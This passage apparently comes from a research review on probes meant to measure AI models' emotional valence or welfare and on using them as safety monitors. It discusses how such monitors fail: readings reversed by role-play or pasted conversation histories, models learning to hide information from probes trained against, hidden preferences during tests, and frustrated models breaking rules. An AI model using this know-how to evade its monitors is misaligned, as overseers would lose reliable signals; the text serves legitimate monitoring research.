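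More demanding criteria would help to tell valence apart from such beliefs, but Williams finds them mostly untested. The first criterion is motivation. Someone with a headache may take a painkiller, which changes the feeling without changing its cause, and none of the three studies tested whether a model acts to change its own state in this way. Ren and colleagues came closest to testing for avoidance by giving models a tool for ending a conversation. The models used it more in conversations with low experienced utility, though this link was much weaker in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model could both end a conversation and report being less happy about it because it has learned which topics are inappropriate. The researchers also did not steer along the direction their probe found, so they could not show that it caused the models to end conversations.

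Another criterion is *mineness*. A person's pain belongs to that person in a way that a belief about a friend's pain does not. The emotion vectors in Claude seem to lack this property, because the model uses the same ones for itself, the user and fictional characters. Williams allows that some mechanism outside the vectors could mark certain emotions as the model's own, but nobody has found one.

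Valence should also provide a shared scale for comparing options. Williams regards the steering results for the preference vector as the strongest evidence so far for a shared scale that drives choices. He adds that such a scale would be only weak evidence of valence, since people can track changing values without feeling anything.

The last criterion is that moods bias thinking. People and many animals in a bad mood pay more attention to threats, remember more bad events and interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically. None of the three studies looked for these effects.

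Williams proposes an experiment for each gap:

- **Painkiller test.** A model presses one of three unlabelled buttons, which raise, lower or leave alone its reading on a candidate valence direction. If the direction carries valence, the model should go back to the button that raises it, especially when it starts from a low reading.
- **Reward-learning test.** Experimenters steer an untrained model up after good moves in the emoji maze and down after bad ones, with no feedback in the text. If the direction can serve as a learning signal, the model should get better at the maze and stay better for a while after the steering stops.
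- **Persona test.** Experimenters steer the model towards different characters, such as a philosopher and an estate agent, and look for changes in what it seems to enjoy. If abstract debate gets a more positive reading only for the philosopher, that favours role-play.
- **Ambiguity test.** Experimenters collect situations that the model interprets positively about half the time, then check whether steering tips the balance.

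The painkiller test would also help show what a monitor detects, because the name researchers give a direction can be misleading. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered models with their pain direction, the models wrote about being worthless and a failure, and rarely mentioned the body. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* found the same in a smaller experiment, which steered a model on neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". Words such as "guilty", "stupid" or "worthless" appeared in 9 of 10 completions at the second-highest strength and in all 10 at the highest. None of the experiment's 160 completions, across all directions and strengths, contained a word for physical pain. A monitor that used this direction to look for pain would probably detect self-criticism instead.

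### Replies to Williams

The researchers he criticises could reply that they never claimed as much as he asks them to prove. Sofroniew and colleagues recommend interpreting their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these affect its behaviour. They add that the difference between representing emotion concepts and having emotions may not matter for understanding what the model does. Han and colleagues claim only to have found an estimate of progress. This reply works less well for Ren and colleagues, who leave open whether models are conscious but refer throughout to pleasure, pain and how an experience feels.

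They could also point to newer evidence from the OLMo model that used a tool to remove negative steering. It was acting to change its own state, which is the behaviour Williams found missing. It removed the steering more often when the steering was stronger, and more often than it removed steering in random directions. But the model had written some text under the steering before it was offered the tool. Williams warns that a model in this position could be responding to the gloomy tone of its own text instead of to its state. His painkiller test would rule that out by having the model choose before it writes any other text under the steering. The OLMo model also showed no tendency to seek positive steering.

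Berg and Kaiser conclude that the stored valence becomes a property of the zone. This gives Williams some support, because a property of the zone is closer to a value judgement than to a feeling of the model's own.

Jhaveri and colleagues give a more general reply to different critics, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who argue that measurements of AI welfare are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense because nothing ties them to whether the model is in a given state. They say the same training produces both the model and the signs of its welfare, so a developer could create or suppress those signs, and no outside event would reveal the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues answer that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it helps to explain behaviour. On this view, if a developer can train away one sign while everything else stays the same, there was no such state, but if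 training changes all the signs together, it has changed the state.

This is a good defence of monitoring, since a monitor can be useful even to someone with no theory of what it detects. It is a weaker answer to Williams, who asks what *kind* of state explains the behaviour. It also requires stronger evidence, because a state that exists only as an explanation has to predict something researchers did not already know.

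### Three tests on a model that keeps failing

Jhaveri and colleagues proposed three tests for whether talk of functional welfare is justified, and applied them to Gemma-3-27B. The first test is whether different measures change together. They put the model in four difficult situations, each with a matched control. In one, the model attempted impossible puzzles and the user rejected every answer. In another, the user rejected its answers to ordinary requests. In the third, another model played a dismissive user who kept changing the requirements. In the fourth, the user was in crisis but rejected nothing.

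All the measures moved towards distress, but they did not all peak in the same situation. After four rejections of ordinary requests, a judge model's frustration rating for Gemma's final reply rose from 0.33 to 4.58 on a ten-point scale. The frustration probe and a replication of the welfare axis also moved most in this situation. Self-reported negative feeling was highest with the dismissive user, and the desperation probe was highest in the crisis. On the impossible puzzles, the judge's frustration rating was high but the frustration probe barely moved. Jhaveri and colleagues think these are several related states rather than one, which also counts against using one general reading as a warning sign.

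The second test is whether the state predicts behaviour in new situations. Readings from the frustration and desperation probes were only weakly linked to rule-breaking. An increase of one standard deviation, the usual spread of the readings, multiplied the odds of rule-breaking by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. Rejection also had no effect on how well the model corrected arithmetic errors.

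For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Gemma in several ways to make them less frustrated. They gave every copy the same conversation histories, written by the original model, because a calmer model would write calmer text and then read it back. With identical histories, any difference in the readings has to come from the model. The table compares each copy with the original. Its last column comes from a separate test, for which the researchers inserted an error into worked mathematics problems.

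| Fine-tuning | Frustration reading (standard deviations) | Misbehaviour after seven rejections (percentage points) | Repair of inserted errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions in a neutral tone, with practice at fixing errors | −0.31 | −16.3 | About the same |
| Worked solutions in a calm tone, without that practice | −0.32 | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Worked solutions in a calm tone, with that practice | −0.42 | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
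| Training towards a joyful character | −0.66 | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −1.07 | −39.1 | −22.7 |

Every copy had lower readings and broke fewer rules, so the model passed this test. But most of the improvement also appeared after neutral histories, so the training had made the copies better behaved in general, not just more resilient to rejection.

In the last row, the documents about failure produced the lowest frustration and the least misbehaviour, but they did by far the most damage to the model's ability to repair errors. A probe's frustration reading can fall because the model no longer detects its failures. A developer who chose a training method by the first two columns alone would have picked the worst option for any task where mistakes matter.

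All of these results come from one model. The last two methods in the table had only one training run each, and each of the four difficult situations had only twelve test scenarios.

### Scores that change meaning during a conversation

A direction that passes every test at the start of a conversation might still give reversed scores by the end. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for factual correctness and for ethics in Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a classifier on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to identify the right answer. To track the direction over a conversation, they subtracted the classifier's score for each wrong answer from its score for the right answer and summed the differences. This sum, which they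 call the *margin*, is positive when the direction works and negative when it has reversed.

The first test was a short conversation in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers. By the end, both margins were negative, so the "ethics" direction gave higher scores to unethical answers. These directions may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the right one.

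The team therefore fitted a new factual direction using both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it gave correct readings in either case. The new direction still reversed in two longer role-play conversations, one in which the model discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. It reversed only for questions on the topic of the conversation, while questions about basic science kept roughly their usual scores. Gemma's answers followed the same pattern, as its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, but it still got 95% of the general questions right. So a developer could not detect the problem by checking the monitor on a few standard questions with known answers.

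The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Replaying a script written by another model had about the same effect as a conversation the model wrote itself, which suggests that a user could disturb a monitor's readings by pasting in a suitable conversation history.

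The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so the problem may be worse in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. But they tested only a small set of conversations, and they report a reversal for ethics only in opposite-day conversations.

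A reading that changes with the role can still be useful. Developers would want to know, for example, that the preference vector scored harmful answers above harmless ones when Gemma played the evil persona. But in such cases the score reflects what the current character favours, so a rule such as "block any plan that scores low" would block bad plans when the model plays a helpful assistant and allow them when it plays a villain. A monitor would also need a way to tell which character is active, and its developers would have to check the direction separately for each character.

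### Training against the score

Once developers have a score they trust, they may be tempted to train the model to improve it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes something similar for factual accuracy, training a model by rewarding it for text that probes rate as correct. This could greatly reduce the human work needed for supervision, because a simple probe can score far more text than people can check.

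Training a model to score well on a probe can raise the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a probe for honest plans adds two numbers from the model's activation. The first is higher when the plan is honest, and the second is higher when it is politely worded, because politeness happened to go with honesty in the examples used to fit the probe. A dishonest, blunt plan at (−1, −1) scores −2. Training could move the activation to (−1, 3), which raises the score to 2 but leaves the plan just as dishonest.

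If the probe measures the model being trained, that model could also learn to represent the information in directions the probe doesn't cover. Earlier experiments found that sentiment and preferences remain readable after researchers remove the main direction, so other directions can carry the same information. The probe's readings would then be reassuring while the model continued to use the information. Applying the probe to a separate, frozen model prevents this failure, but the trained model could still learn to write text that gets inaccurate readings from the frozen one.

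Jhaveri and colleagues raise a related concern that training functional welfare states away altogether might suppress only their expression and leave behind dispositions that are harder to detect. They want to keep these states within a harmless range instead, which still requires a measure that the training has not spoiled. Developers could keep some probes out of training and fit new ones afterwards. If the readings from the probe used in training improve much more than those from the others, the model has probably learned to improve that probe's readings without improving the underlying states as much.

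### False alarms and averages

Even an unspoiled direction has to separate good from bad well enough to be useful. If the scores of two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, Cohen's d determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

A d converts to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The evaluation-aware model's value readings for test prompts and ordinary prompts differed by a d of 0.7, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. The preference vector's d of 1.9 for true and false statements in Gemma gives 0.91. The frustration probe's link with misbehaviour corresponds to a d of roughly 0.27 and an AUROC of only 0.58.

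Because harmful turns are rare, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.91 could still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one turn in 10,000 involves a harmful plan, and a monitor catches 95% of these turns while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million turns, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, would be correct.

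None of the three directions above comes close to matching that monitor. The table uses thresholds at which each direction raises false alarms on 1% of harmless turns. Its figures assume that each d measures the gap between harmful and harmless turns, though none of the d values measured that gap.

| Cohen's d | AUROC | Harmful turns caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.58 | 2% | 0.02% |
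| 0.7 | 0.69 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 34% | 0.3% |
| 4.0 | 0.998 | 95% | 0.9% |

To catch 95% of harmful turns with half of its alarms correct, the monitor would need a d of about 5.4. Some probes reach values this high under easy conditions. Martorell and Bianchi's probes had a d between 1.54 and 6.29 on texts written to express one extreme or the other.

A monitor whose alarms are nearly always wrong can still be useful as a first filter. In the worked example, reviewers would need to check only 1% of all turns to find 95% of the harmful ones, and harmful turns would be about 94 times as common among the flagged turns as among all turns. Whether this is practical depends on how much time and labor the second check takes. Another model could easily read 10,000 transcripts, but stopping an agent 10,000 times to wait for a person would take a lot of both. The second check also has to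 use evidence beyond the transcript, because a reviewer who sees only the transcript will dismiss the alarm if the plan looks innocent there.

A shift in a model's average score is much easier to detect than a shift in a single reading. Suppose a training run raises a model's scores for a set of harmful options by a tenth of a standard deviation. A single reading would distinguish the model before training from the model after it with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. With 10,000 independent readings from each, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of √(2/10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations. The shift is about seven times as large, so it would be easy to detect.

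Averages don't help detect rare events, however. If one turn in 10,000 scores four spreads higher than the rest, the average rises by only 0.0004 of the spread. For that rise to be even twice the typical chance difference, an audit would need about 50 million readings from each model. An audit of averages could therefore detect that a model has come to treat deleting tests as more desirable in general, but miss a model that treats it as desirable on only one occasion.

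Taking more readings also doesn't remove errors they all share. If users bring harder problems one month, frustration readings may rise although the model is the same. Scores can also shift because a model detects that it is being tested, as the evaluation-aware model's value readings did. Turns from one conversation are not independent, so 10,000 turns from 100 conversations carry much less information than 10,000 separate conversations. Running the same texts through both models, as in the third test of Jhaveri and colleagues, removes differences in subject matter and tone.

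Even with fixed texts, training may have changed the direction itself. The preference probe for the ordinary Qwen assistant gave no useful information about the copy that others had fine-tuned into a sadist, and an audit should catch that kind of change. Developers can test for a changed direction by checking whether the old one still predicts the new model's choices. This check would not expose a model that had learned to hide its preferences during tests, because it relies on the model's choices reflecting those preferences.
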